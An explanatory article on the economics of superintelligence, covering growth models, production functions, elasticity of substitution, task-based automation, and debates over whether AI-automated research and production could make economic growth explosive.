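# The economics of superintelligence: prices, investment and output when AI can do most work

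## What does superintelligence mean in economic terms?

The economics of superintelligence is the study of how growth, prices, wages and investment would change if machines did most of the work people do now. The subject is recent, but most of its tools come from growth theory, an older branch of economics that tries to explain why rich countries have become steadily richer since the nineteenth century. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) asks a question that recurs throughout the field: what if machines "can perform every task a human can", with AI doing the cognitive tasks and AI plus advanced robots doing the physical ones?

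### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most human cognitive work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions of both terms vary. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence, repeated in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), covers any mind that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest". *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) sets a higher bar for AGI than most, requiring it to do all cognitive tasks as well as skilled humans. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) requires AGI only to match the median person on most cognitive tasks. It requires superintelligence to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts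 who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. OpenAI's charter ties AGI to economic impact, but according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), it leaves unclear which tasks count and how many make up "most".

Economists can mostly ignore these disputes because their models compare the cost of using a machine for each task with the cost of using a person. Intelligence itself does not appear in the models. A system that could pass any exam but cost 10,000 dollars an hour to run would displace very few accountants.

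As of December 2026, no public system meets the definition of superintelligence. AI outperforms human experts on some cognitive tasks but does worse than ordinary people on others. Genewein and colleagues list among AI's results a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, and a batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many in a form that a computer can check. AI has also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count as AGI. Robotics is improving more slowly, so physical work lags behind.

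### Work that a factory can make

Capital consists of produced goods used to make other goods, including machines, buildings, chips and trained models. Because it comes out of output, an economy that produces more can also invest more. Labour doesn't grow with output in this way. A company can hire workers away from other work, but an economy that wants more workers has to wait for children to grow up or for migrants to arrive. Trammell and Korinek start their analysis from this difference between capital and labour, and the scarcer of the two holds output back.

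AGI would move cognitive work from one side of that divide to the other. A trained model is a file that runs on any sufficiently powerful computer. Its owner can pause it or run ten thousand more copies, each with everything the original has learned. The size of this workforce then depends on compute, the computing power available to train and run AI, and factories can make more of it. In lecture slides from May 2026, Jones calls such AI agents "virtual remote workers". Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration, which is a good comparison except that robots add to the world's workforce instead of moving from one part of it to another.

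Genewein and colleagues call the result "Cognitive Industrialization", in which cognitive work becomes a standard commodity with interchangeable suppliers. They estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, so a job costing a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. These figures are extrapolations, and they concede that useful work may keep moving to larger models that need more compute. But even if the cost only halved each year, the billion-dollar job would cost about a million dollars after ten years.

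Superintelligence could find ideas that people would have reached much later or never, which extra copies of an ordinary worker might not do. In growth models, new ideas make all other inputs more productive. This effect is separate from that of adding workers, and an economy could get a lot of one and little of the other.

### The production function and diminishing returns

A production function is a formula for how much output a firm or an economy gets from its inputs. The most common one, named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, is

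$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *A* is the level of technology and α is a number between zero and one. Take a parcel company. *K* is its vans and depot, *L* is its drivers' hours, *A* is how cleverly it plans its routes, and *Y* is parcels delivered.

If the company doubles both its vans and its drivers, it delivers twice as many parcels. If it buys vans and hires nobody, the first few help because drivers no longer wait for repairs, but later ones mostly sit in the yard. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. With α at one third, a common value, doubling an economy's capital alone raises output by only 26 percent, and doubling output takes eight times the capital. Every van wears out at the same rate, however little it adds, so eventually all the company's investment goes to replacing worn-out vans and growth stops.

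In the standard model, an economy cannot keep growing for ever through saving and building alone; it also needs better technology. American figures are consistent with this. According to Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2015), output per hour in private business grew 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2013, and 2.0 points of that came from total factor productivity, the part of growth that capital and the make-up of the workforce do not explain. Jones counts investment brought about by better technology as part of technology's contribution, so capital's contribution is smaller here than under the older method. Returns to capital diminish because there is too little labour to go with it. AI interests growth theorists because this reason for the slowdown would disappear if capital could do the workers' job too.

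### Factor shares

All the value a firm adds becomes someone's income. Suppose the parcel company adds 900,000 dollars of value in a year, pays 600,000 in wages and leaves 300,000 for the owners of the vans and the depot. Its labour share is two thirds and its capital share is one third. For a country, the labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and most of the rest goes to owners of capital.

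In the Cobb–Douglas formula, with competitive markets, capital's share of income is its exponent, α, and labour's is 1 − α, however much of each there is. For a long time this seemed to describe the world fairly well. The economist Nicholas Kaldor counted stable shares among the basic facts of growth, and the American labour share averaged 65.8 percent between 1948 and 2000. By 2012 it had fallen to 61.3 percent, and Jones was unsure how to interpret the decline.

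### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of vans, and firms respond by using 5 percent more vans per driver, the elasticity is one half.

When the elasticity of substitution is zero, inputs work only in fixed proportions. If every van needs one driver, ten drivers and twenty vans make ten delivery rounds, and the other ten vans are worthless. At one, the Cobb–Douglas case, the company can partly make up for missing drivers with larger vans, parcel lockers and better software. Each addition of equipment raises output, but by less than the one before. At infinity, a self-driving van that also carries parcels to the door does everything that a driver with a van does. The company's output is the sum of its human and machine rounds, so it can grow without hiring anyone.

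A single formula, which Trammell and Korinek also use, covers all these cases. Leaving out its technology terms, and starting from an economy where capital earns one third of income, it is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{2}{3}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\varepsilon - 1}{\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the elasticity. Start with capital, labour and output all at 1, hold labour there, and multiply capital.

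| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the capital | Output with 100 times the capital | Labour share with 100 times the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 99.5% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 67% |
| Infinity | 4.0 | 34.0 | 2% |

The rows describe very different societies, and the only thing that differs between them is ε. When it is low, a flood of machines hardly raises output, and almost all the income goes to the workers whom the machines cannot do without. When it is high, output soars and the workers' share of it shrinks towards nothing. (A small share of a huge total can still be a good wage, so the last column does not settle whether workers end up poorer.)

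Trammell and Korinek read the evidence as showing that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is at or below one today. They see the central question as whether and when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. Past data can't be used to answer this, because they come from an economy in which machines couldn't operate without people.

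The elasticity of substitution also applies to the things people buy. It is very high between two brands of petrol, which are almost interchangeable, and zero between left and right shoes, which people need in pairs.

### The task model

So far we have treated labour as a single input, which is a poor fit for a technology that takes over jobs piece by piece. Most economists who write about AI therefore use a task model, in which production consists of many tasks, each done by labour or capital, whichever is cheaper. At the parcel company, for example, software already plans the routes and machines sort the parcels, while people do the driving and hand over the parcels.

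A simple version goes back to the economist Joseph Zeira. As Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, present it, people do every task that nobody has automated yet, and capital does the others. If firms divide their workers and machines sensibly among the tasks, the whole economy boils down to the Cobb–Douglas formula above, with a new meaning for α. It is now the share of tasks that machines do, weighted by importance. Long-run growth in output per person is

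$$g_y = \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha}$$

where *g_A* is the growth rate of technology. Dividing by 1 − α captures a feedback: better technology raises output, some of the extra output becomes new capital, and the new capital raises output again. The more tasks capital can do, the stronger the feedback. If technology improves by 1.33 percent a year, growth is 2 percent when machines do a third of the tasks, 2.7 percent when they do half and 13 percent when they do nine tenths. When they do everything, the formula divides by zero.

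Under this version, growth and the capital share should both have risen, because automation has been going on for at least 200 years, but neither did over most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues account for this by assuming that tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so a weak link, an essential task that improves slowly, limits total output.

The task model also helps show where the gains from automation come from. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply one to key sectors of the American economy. Their preliminary estimates are that, within tasks, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. Automating a task may save little at first, but the larger gain comes later because productivity in that task then grows at the faster rate of capital.

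### Real GDP, levels and growth rates

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value that a country adds in producing goods and services in a year. If a parcel company charges 5 dollars for a delivery and spends 1 dollar on fuel, it adds 4 dollars, and the fuel counts towards the fuel seller's output. Real GDP is adjusted for inflation, so if every price doubles but the country produces the same goods and services, real GDP does not change.

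People often confuse the level of GDP with its growth rate, and this seriously distorts arguments about AI. Suppose two economies start at the same size and grow at 2 percent a year. In the first, AI raises output by 20 percent once, and growth then returns to 2 percent. In the second, AI gives no immediate boost but permanently raises growth to 3 percent. The first economy stays larger for almost nineteen years, but after fifty years it is 3.2 times its original size and the second is 4.4 times. A forecast that AI will "add 20 percent to GDP" therefore means little unless we know how many years the gain will take and whether growth will then fall back.

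### The record that forecasts have to beat

For most of history the world economy barely grew. The table gives average yearly growth rates compiled by the economist Thomas Piketty and reproduced in Zucman's *Income growth in the long run*. The last column is calculated from the first.

| Period | World output | World population | Output per person | Years for output to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
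| 0–1700 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | about 700 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | about 140 |
| 1820–1913 | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% | about 47 |
| 1913–2012 | 3.0% | 1.4% | 1.6% | about 23 |

The early GDP figures in Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* are imprecise reconstructions, and the series joins three databases covering successive periods to reach back to year 1. There is no doubt, though, that growth was slow for centuries and then sped up. In OECD's *The World Economy*, the historian Angus Maddison estimated that average income rose only about 50 percent between 1000 and 1820, and that world output grew 3.9 percent a year between 1950 and 1998, its fastest half-century of growth.

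Some countries have grown faster for a few decades. Income per person grew 4 to 5 percent a year in Europe and Japan between 1950 and 1980, and about 8 percent in China more recently. These countries were catching up, largely by adopting methods that already existed elsewhere. Zucman puts the norm for countries at the frontier at 1 to 2 percent. Economists writing about AI use "explosive growth" to mean growth in world output of 30 percent a year or more. Growth of 30 percent is ten times the average for 1913–2012 and would double the world economy in under three years.

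Economists usually use the United States to represent the technological frontier, and its growth has been surprisingly steady. Income per person rose from around 3,000 dollars in 1870 to more than 50,000 in 2014, in 2009 prices, or about 2 percent a year. Growth was a little slower before 1929 (1.76 percent) and a little faster from then until 2007 (2.23 percent). Electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived during this period, but none of them visibly changed the trend. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, suggests that it may have taken all of those inventions just to keep growth at 2 percent. If so, AI might be the next invention that keeps growth at that rate rather than raising it.

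Jones warned in 2015, however, that the steady growth of the past 150 years is misleading, because growth has sped up over the very long run. Trammell and Korinek see no reason to rule out another acceleration. Both records are limited evidence, since the 2 percent trend covers a single period in one country and the great acceleration happened only once. But every technology behind the American trend took over some tasks and left the others to people, so the trend is a better guide to partial automation than to an economy in which machines can do all the work.

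## Could growth become explosive once machines replace labour?

If machines can do all work, an economy can grow fast by building more of them, without waiting for more workers. If machines can also do research, each generation of them can be more productive than the last, so growth can speed up year after year. Economists who take explosive growth seriously rely on both effects.

### Machines that build machines

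Suppose the parcel company's vans drive themselves and carry parcels to the door, and the factories that make the vans have no staff either. An economy of such companies has the production function

$$Y = BK$$

where *K* is capital, which now includes AI workers and robots, and *B* is the output that one unit of capital yields in a year. (Most textbooks write *A* instead of *B* and call this the AK model.) Returns to capital do not diminish, because every new machine brings its own labour with it. If the economy invests a share *s* of its output, and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, capital grows by *sBK* − δ*K*. Dividing by *K* gives the growth rate of capital, and so of output:

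$$g = sB - \delta$$

If *B* = 0.4, 100 dollars of capital yields 40 dollars of output a year. If 5 percent of capital wears out each year, an economy that saves 20 percent of its output grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. One that saves 50 percent grows by 15 percent a year and doubles in size every five years.

Three percent is no faster than the world economy grew in the last century, so full automation does not guarantee explosive growth, but it does remove the reason for growth to stop. In the standard model, extra saving speeds up growth only until all the added investment goes to replacing worn-out machines. Under full automation, extra saving raises growth permanently. The growth rate stays constant because each new machine adds as much output as the one before, so output always takes the same time to double.

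To grow by 30 percent, this economy would have to save 87.5 percent of its output. If *B* were 1 instead of 0.4, saving 35 percent would be enough. *B* depends largely on what it costs to build a machine that can replace a worker, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, tried to estimate that cost. They started from a common guess that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and found that computer hardware with that capacity cost about 15,000 dollars. At that cost, growth in their model passes 30 percent once the economy saves about a fifth of its output, even without technological progress. The estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain and leaves out the price of robot bodies, so it fits office work better than physical work such as plumbing.

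*B* can also rise over time. If it rose 5 percent a year in the economy that saves half its output, growth would climb from 15 percent to 35 percent in about fourteen years. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which the number of robots doubles in one year and triples in the next. This kind of acceleration requires people or AI to keep improving the machines.

### Machines that find ideas

Growth theorists describe research with an idea production function, a formula for how fast technology improves. A standard version is

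$$g_A = \theta\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where *g<sub>A</sub>* is the growth rate of technology, *R* is research effort, *A* is the technology already in place and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below one, because a second laboratory partly repeats the work of the first. The exponent β measures how much harder progress gets as technology advances. Old ideas help researchers find new ones, but researchers also tend to find the easy ideas first, and a positive β means that the same effort buys slower percentage growth over time.

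For technology to grow steadily, research effort has to rise fast enough to offset the growing difficulty. This gives

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_R$$

where *g<sub>R</sub>* is the growth rate of research effort. Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that λ/β is about 0.32 for the American economy. They also found that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. The two numbers fit together, since doubling in 13 years means growing 5.5 percent a year, and 0.32 times that is a little under 2 percent.

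A country can expand research for a while by moving people out of other jobs, but in the long run the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population. Growth in technology therefore depends on population growth. If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, technology improves by only about a third of a percent a year, and if that number stops growing, progress gradually slows toward zero.

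Population used to respond to technology, however. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses this to explain why growth accelerated over thousands of years and then stabilised. More ideas meant more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. From about 1880, people in the richest countries responded to higher incomes by having fewer children, which broke the loop. AI could restore it, because more output could pay for more data centres, and the AI running in them could produce more ideas.

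The condition for this takes three steps to derive. Let capital do the research, so that *R* = *K*, and let production follow *Y* = *AK*<sup>α</sup> with the number of human workers fixed. If capital keeps pace with output, *K* is proportional to *AK*<sup>α</sup>, and therefore to *A*<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>. Putting this into the idea production function gives

$$g_A \propto A^{\frac{\lambda}{1-\alpha}-\beta}$$

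When the exponent is positive, better technology makes technology improve faster, and growth accelerates without limit. That happens when

$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

With Bloom's figure of 0.32, α has to exceed 0.68. Today α is about a third, so the sum is only 0.65, and automating research but not production would not be enough. But α does not have to reach one. Erdil and Besiroglu stress that growth would accelerate even if doubling all the machines did not quite double output, and even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

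Accelerating growth of this kind is called hyperbolic. Unlike in steady growth, infinitely many doublings happen in a finite time. If output first takes 23 years to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, all of them fit into 46 years.

Trammell and Korinek put the main models into one framework, and their results depend mostly on which kind of work machines take over:

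| What machines can do | Further assumption | What happens to growth |
|---|---|---|
| All production | Technology stands still | Fast but constant |
| All production | Technology improves at a constant rate | The growth rate itself keeps rising |
| All production | Land and other natural resources earn a fixed 5% of income | More than ten times faster, but constant |
| Research only | λ/β below 1 | A temporary surge, then modestly faster growth |
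| Research only | λ/β above 1 | Accelerates without limit |
| Research only | Experiments must follow one another | Faster, up to a ceiling |
| Production and research | Any positive λ/β | Accelerates without limit |

In the rows where machines do research only, production still needs people, and machines cannot make up for a shortage of them. The condition for explosive growth is then stricter, because λ/β has to exceed one on its own. If λ/β is one third, automating research would not make growth explosive. It would raise technology's long-run growth rate from one third of the population growth rate to one half of it.

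The temporary surge could still be large. Trammell and Korinek calculate that, with software as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months. A surge in research might also lead to robots that automate production, which would move the economy to the bottom row of the table before the surge ran out.

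### Software and chips

An average for the whole economy may be wrong for AI research, because research effort yields far more in some fields than in others. The efficiency of computer chips doubled about every 18 months for decades, while the number of people working on them grew only a fifth as fast. Trammell and Korinek infer a λ/β of about 5 for chips, assuming that chip researchers did not benefit much from advances elsewhere. They put λ/β above one for AI software, because the computing needed for a given ability has roughly halved each year while the number of AI researchers has not quite doubled.

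Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, built a model in which advances in software and chips speed up further advances in both. Better software makes AI researchers more productive, and they improve both software and chips. Better chips make it possible to run more AI researchers. AI also raises output in the rest of the economy, which pays for more chips and research. Growth accelerates if the combined effect of these feedback loops outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

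*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports that AI would need to do only 13 percent of the tasks in every sector to make growth explosive. At 8 percent, the long-run growth rate would double. Automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to acceleration as automating one in the production of ordinary goods. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, output becomes infinite within six years.

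Davidson and colleagues call growth explosive when its rate keeps rising, whether or not it reaches 30 percent in our lifetimes, and they note that an economy just past the threshold might take many decades to take off. The 13 percent figure also assumes Cobb–Douglas production. If tasks are poor substitutes, the ones left to people become weak links that limit output, as in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. Davidson and colleagues reply that growth can still accelerate if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, so their result depends on the speed of automation as well as its extent.

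The software loop would be the quickest because it needs no new factories. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether it could sustain itself with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. AI would have to take over more kinds of research task, or the remaining human tasks would hold it back. It would also have to do more research per chip, or the same chips would just be spread across more tasks. For the loop to sustain itself, each doubling of cumulative research would have to more than double both the range of tasks AI can do and the research it does per chip.

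Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 doublings for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, just enough for the loop to sustain itself. In simulations that allow for uncertainty in the data, the loop sustains itself 49 percent of the time. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, which accounts for almost half of the uncertainty about the result. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the chips needed to run experiments and train new AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists training data and computing power for experiments as two things that could slow the loop, so 49 percent is probably too high.

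The research organisation Forethought reached a similar figure by judgement. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, it put the chance that software alone could sustain acceleration at about 50 percent. Its estimates were about 65 percent for a loop through better chip designs and about 80 percent for one through building more chips. The loops that are more likely to work are also slower, because they depend on laboratories and factories.

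Models with the same ingredients can predict much slower growth when computing power is scarce. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares a world where AI can fully replace workers and researchers with one where it only assists them. Across thousands of model settings for 2025 to 2045, replacement added an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, with a median of 2.6. The gain reached 25 points or more only where AI agents made up at least 90 percent of the research workforce. Sytsma assumed that the agents were safe and were deployed smoothly.

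### Nordhaus's tests

If explosive growth were coming, some signs of it might already be visible in economic statistics. William Nordhaus looked for them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), where "singularity" means a point after which growth rises very steeply. In his model, growth accelerates as the economy accumulates information capital, such as computers and software, which improves quickly and replaces other inputs. In one simulation, capital becomes 10 percent more productive each year and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25, slightly above the Cobb–Douglas value of 1. Growth changes little for decades, then rises extremely steeply after about 70 years.

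Nordhaus's 2017 draft lists six tests and applies them to American data:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Unclear; the elasticity is close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | No; it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Yes, but the threshold is about a century away |
| Capital is growing faster than output | No |
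| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but the threshold is over a century away |
| Statisticians are missing rapid productivity growth outside the technology industries | No |

The distances in the table come from extending past trends. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year at around the time capital earns 80 percent of income. Capital's share has been rising by less than half a percentage point a year, and at that rate it would reach 80 percent in about 2100. The published version also looks at wages and the price of capital goods. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, capital goods other than computers were getting cheaper only slowly and wage growth was slowing, so neither trend points to a singularity soon.

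Trammell and Korinek report that one of them has extended the tests to 2025 and come to the same conclusions. They doubt that the tests could give much warning, though, because if the explosion begins inside AI research, the rest of the economy might look normal until shortly before it. This is a fair reply, but anyone who makes it can't cite today's growth figures as evidence of a coming explosion either, and has to rely on measurements of AI research itself. The tests are better evidence against the slower route, in which machines gradually crowd out labour across the economy.

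### Are ideas running out?

Bloom's finding is the main empirical reason to doubt that growth would become explosive. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) cites it against Erdil and Besiroglu, and argues that the return on research would fall from 0.32 towards zero as AI researchers multiplied. The essay also objects that ideas useful in one industry may not help others. A better way to make pizza does little for hamburgers, so a pizzeria may enjoy increasing returns while the economy as a whole does not.

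Growth could still be fast for a long time even if new ideas get harder to find. Suppose λ = 1 and β = 3, which is close to Bloom's ratio, and technology is growing by 2 percent a year when research effort rises 100-fold and stays there. Progress is very fast at first, then slows as the easy gains run out. By the time it is back to 2 percent, technology is 4.6 times its starting level. This takes about 17 years, compared with 78 at the old pace. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for an even larger jump, a century of progress in under a decade, on the grounds that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year and the supply of AI thinking grows hundreds of times faster.

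Bloom's estimate may also be too pessimistic for AI. As countries put more people into research, they probably hired less able people, which makes ideas look harder to find than they are. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu think this explains about half of the measured decline. Correcting for it raises λ/β to about 0.6. A company that runs AI researchers does not face this problem, because it can copy its best one. At 0.6, growth accelerates once α passes 0.4, not far above today's level.

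All of these estimates come from periods when research effort grew fairly smoothly. Nobody knows whether they hold after a hundredfold jump in effort, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the return to research outside steady growth among the things economists still need to measure.

In other theories, growth is limited by how much research can be done at once. If each experiment has to wait for the result of the last, a million researchers may be barely faster than a thousand. Growth may also be limited by the profit that research brings. A company pays for research because it expects to lead its market for a while, so it has little reason to invest if rivals overtake every invention within weeks. Trammell and Korinek take both possibilities seriously. In models where profit is the limit, automating research may not raise growth at all.

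### What the mathematics results show

In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had been trying to prove for decades, which shows that a machine can do original research and not just help with it. It also suggests that in some fields a shortage of researchers held back progress more than a shortage of findable ideas did.

We cannot infer β from a burst of discoveries, because a sudden jump in research effort produces one whether ideas get harder to find slowly or quickly, as in the example of the hundredfold increase. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how much more computing the next batch of equally important theorems takes.

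Mathematics is also an unusually easy case for AI because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can often check it. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University, argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks slow progress. AI can do nearly every step in pure mathematics, but drug development still requires giving patients the drug and waiting to see what happens. If trials take up half of a project's time, making everything else instantaneous only doubles its speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise predicts the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones in particle physics and drug development.

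In the growth models, *A* is the productivity of the whole economy, and a famous theorem may add nothing to it for years. Software research looks more like mathematics than medicine, so the results are better evidence for the software loop than for a general explosion of output.

### Physical limits and infinite output

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity on a definite date, which no real economy can do. Davidson reports that his colleague David Roodman fitted a simple curve to world output since 10,000 BCE, and that the curve reaches infinity by 2047 if extended. Some critics take such results as proof that the models are wrong.

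Growth formulas that run to infinity can still describe what happens on the way, though they are certainly wrong about the last stretch. Similarly, a formula for the spread of a virus can be right for weeks even though it eventually predicts more infected people than exist. For the economy, we need to know whether limits start to hold growth back before it reaches 30 percent or long after.

A rough calculation suggests that physical limits on energy would let the economy grow far beyond its present size. People use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface. If energy use grew in step with output, an economy growing by 30 percent a year would take about 32 years to use as much energy as all that sunlight provides, and would by then be 5,000 times its present size. Using energy more efficiently can allow further growth. Nordhaus calculates that the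 energy needed for a given amount of computing has fallen about ten-trillion-fold since the ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. These figures don't show that builders could put up power stations fast enough.

A related complaint is that *Y* = *BK* requires the exponent on capital to be exactly one. If it is even slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually set in, according to the Foundation for American Innovation essay. They may set in very slowly, though. With an exponent of 0.95, a hundred times the capital still produces 79 times the output. Trammell and Korinek get this exponent by giving natural resources a 5 percent share of income, which is more than they earn today. If technology improves by 1.33 percent a year, long-run growth is about 27 percent, compared with 2 percent when machines do a third of the work.

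Growth could therefore accelerate for some time and then level off. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research this way. Progress is self-reinforcing while each round of improvement outweighs the added difficulty of the next, but rising difficulty can later end that period. The Foundation for American Innovation essay similarly predicts a speed-up that could be "quite dramatic" but would not sustain 30 percent growth.

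Erdil and Besiroglu review three arguments for explosive growth and nine against it, and conclude that there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. They find the argument from physical limits weak because its supporters rarely say how much growth the limits would allow. They give more weight to regulation, which could keep AI out of much of the economy, and to the possibility that a few essential tasks will remain hard to automate for a long time.

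## How much does output rise when only some work becomes almost free?

AI may do some kinds of work for almost nothing long before it can do the rest. For example, software and translation could become nearly free while nursing and plumbing cost what they do now. Growth theorists can calculate how much richer this would make an economy, and for most plausible numbers the gain is smaller than people expect. They disagree more about how long the situation would last.

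### Weak links

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because rubber seals called O-rings had turned brittle in the cold and leaked. The crew would have died even if every other part had worked perfectly. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on the idea that one failed part can ruin the whole, and growth theory's concept of weak links comes from his theory.

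The parcel company has weak links too. If route planning became perfect and free, each driver would deliver somewhat more parcels, but the company would still need people to drive the vans and climb the stairs, and extra route plans couldn't replace them.

Aghion and colleagues applied this reasoning to AI. In their model, machines take over one task after another at a pace the modeller chooses. Each time, workers move to the remaining tasks, which then get more labour, while the existing machines are spread over more tasks, so each automated task gets less capital. Growth can become explosive in this model if AI takes over all the work of producing both goods and ideas. If it takes over less than that, the sectors that are hardest to improve limit growth, as *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises the result.

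Jones and Tonetti let firms decide when to automate. Their model has two parts:

$$Y = Z\left(\int_0^1 \alpha_i\,Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}, \qquad Y_i = \psi_{ki}K_i + \psi_{\ell i}L_i$$

*Y<sub>i</sub>* is the amount of task *i* that gets done, α<sub>*i*</sub> is the task's importance, and *Z* covers other influences on productivity. The two ψ terms are the amounts of that task that one machine and one worker can do. The plus sign in the second formula means that machines can fully replace workers within a task. The elasticity of substitution across tasks is σ, which Jones and Tonetti set below one. A machine can therefore replace the person who sorts parcels, but extra sorting can't replace driving.

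### The gain from infinitely productive tasks

Suppose machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. Call those tasks *F*, for free, and the others *R*, for the rest. Leaving out *Z*, the production function becomes

$$Y^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} = \alpha_F\,Y_F^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \alpha_R\,Y_R^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

In competitive markets, each group's share of income equals its share of the right-hand side. If the *F* tasks earn a share *s* today, the *R* term is (1 − *s*) times the left-hand side. Now let *Y<sub>F</sub>* go to infinity. Because σ is below one, the exponent is negative and the *F* term shrinks to zero. The *R* term stays as it was, so the new level of output, *Y*′, satisfies

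$$Y'^{\,\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} = (1-s)\,Y^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

and therefore

$$\frac{Y'}{Y} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Only two numbers matter: how much the economy now spends on the tasks that become free, and how well tasks substitute for one another.

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American GDP. With σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so output is multiplied by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2 percent. Jones says in talks, as a rule of thumb, that infinite software would make Americans just 2 percent richer. With σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer in their March 2026 draft, the gain is only 0.9 percent.

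Cognitive work is a far larger part of the economy. Workers earn about two thirds of national income, and Jones and Tonetti assume half of this pays for work someone could do remotely on a computer, so *s* is one third. With σ = 0.3, the formula gives 1.5<sup>0.43</sup>, a gain of 19 percent (their draft gives 1.18). If the change took ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth, nearly doubling the American rate. Growth would then fall back.

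The gain depends heavily on σ. The table shows the factor by which output rises:

| Share of spending that goes to the tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
| 33% (half of all labour) | 1.19 | 1.50 | 3.4 | 38 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 billion |

As σ approaches 1, the exponent σ/(1 − σ) grows without limit. When σ equals 1, the Cobb–Douglas case, output becomes infinite if even a single task becomes infinitely productive. Jones and Tonetti find this absurd and see it as a reason to think σ is lower. Computing since the 1970s supports their view. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to then, but Jones points out that we are not 100 million times more productive. People have still had to decide which matrices are worth inverting, even though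 computers can invert them almost instantly.

The σ = 0.3 column also shows that most of the gain comes late. Making 90 percent of the economy free multiplies output by 2.7. Raising that share to 99 percent multiplies output by 2.7 again, although this second step covers only a tenth as much of the original economy.

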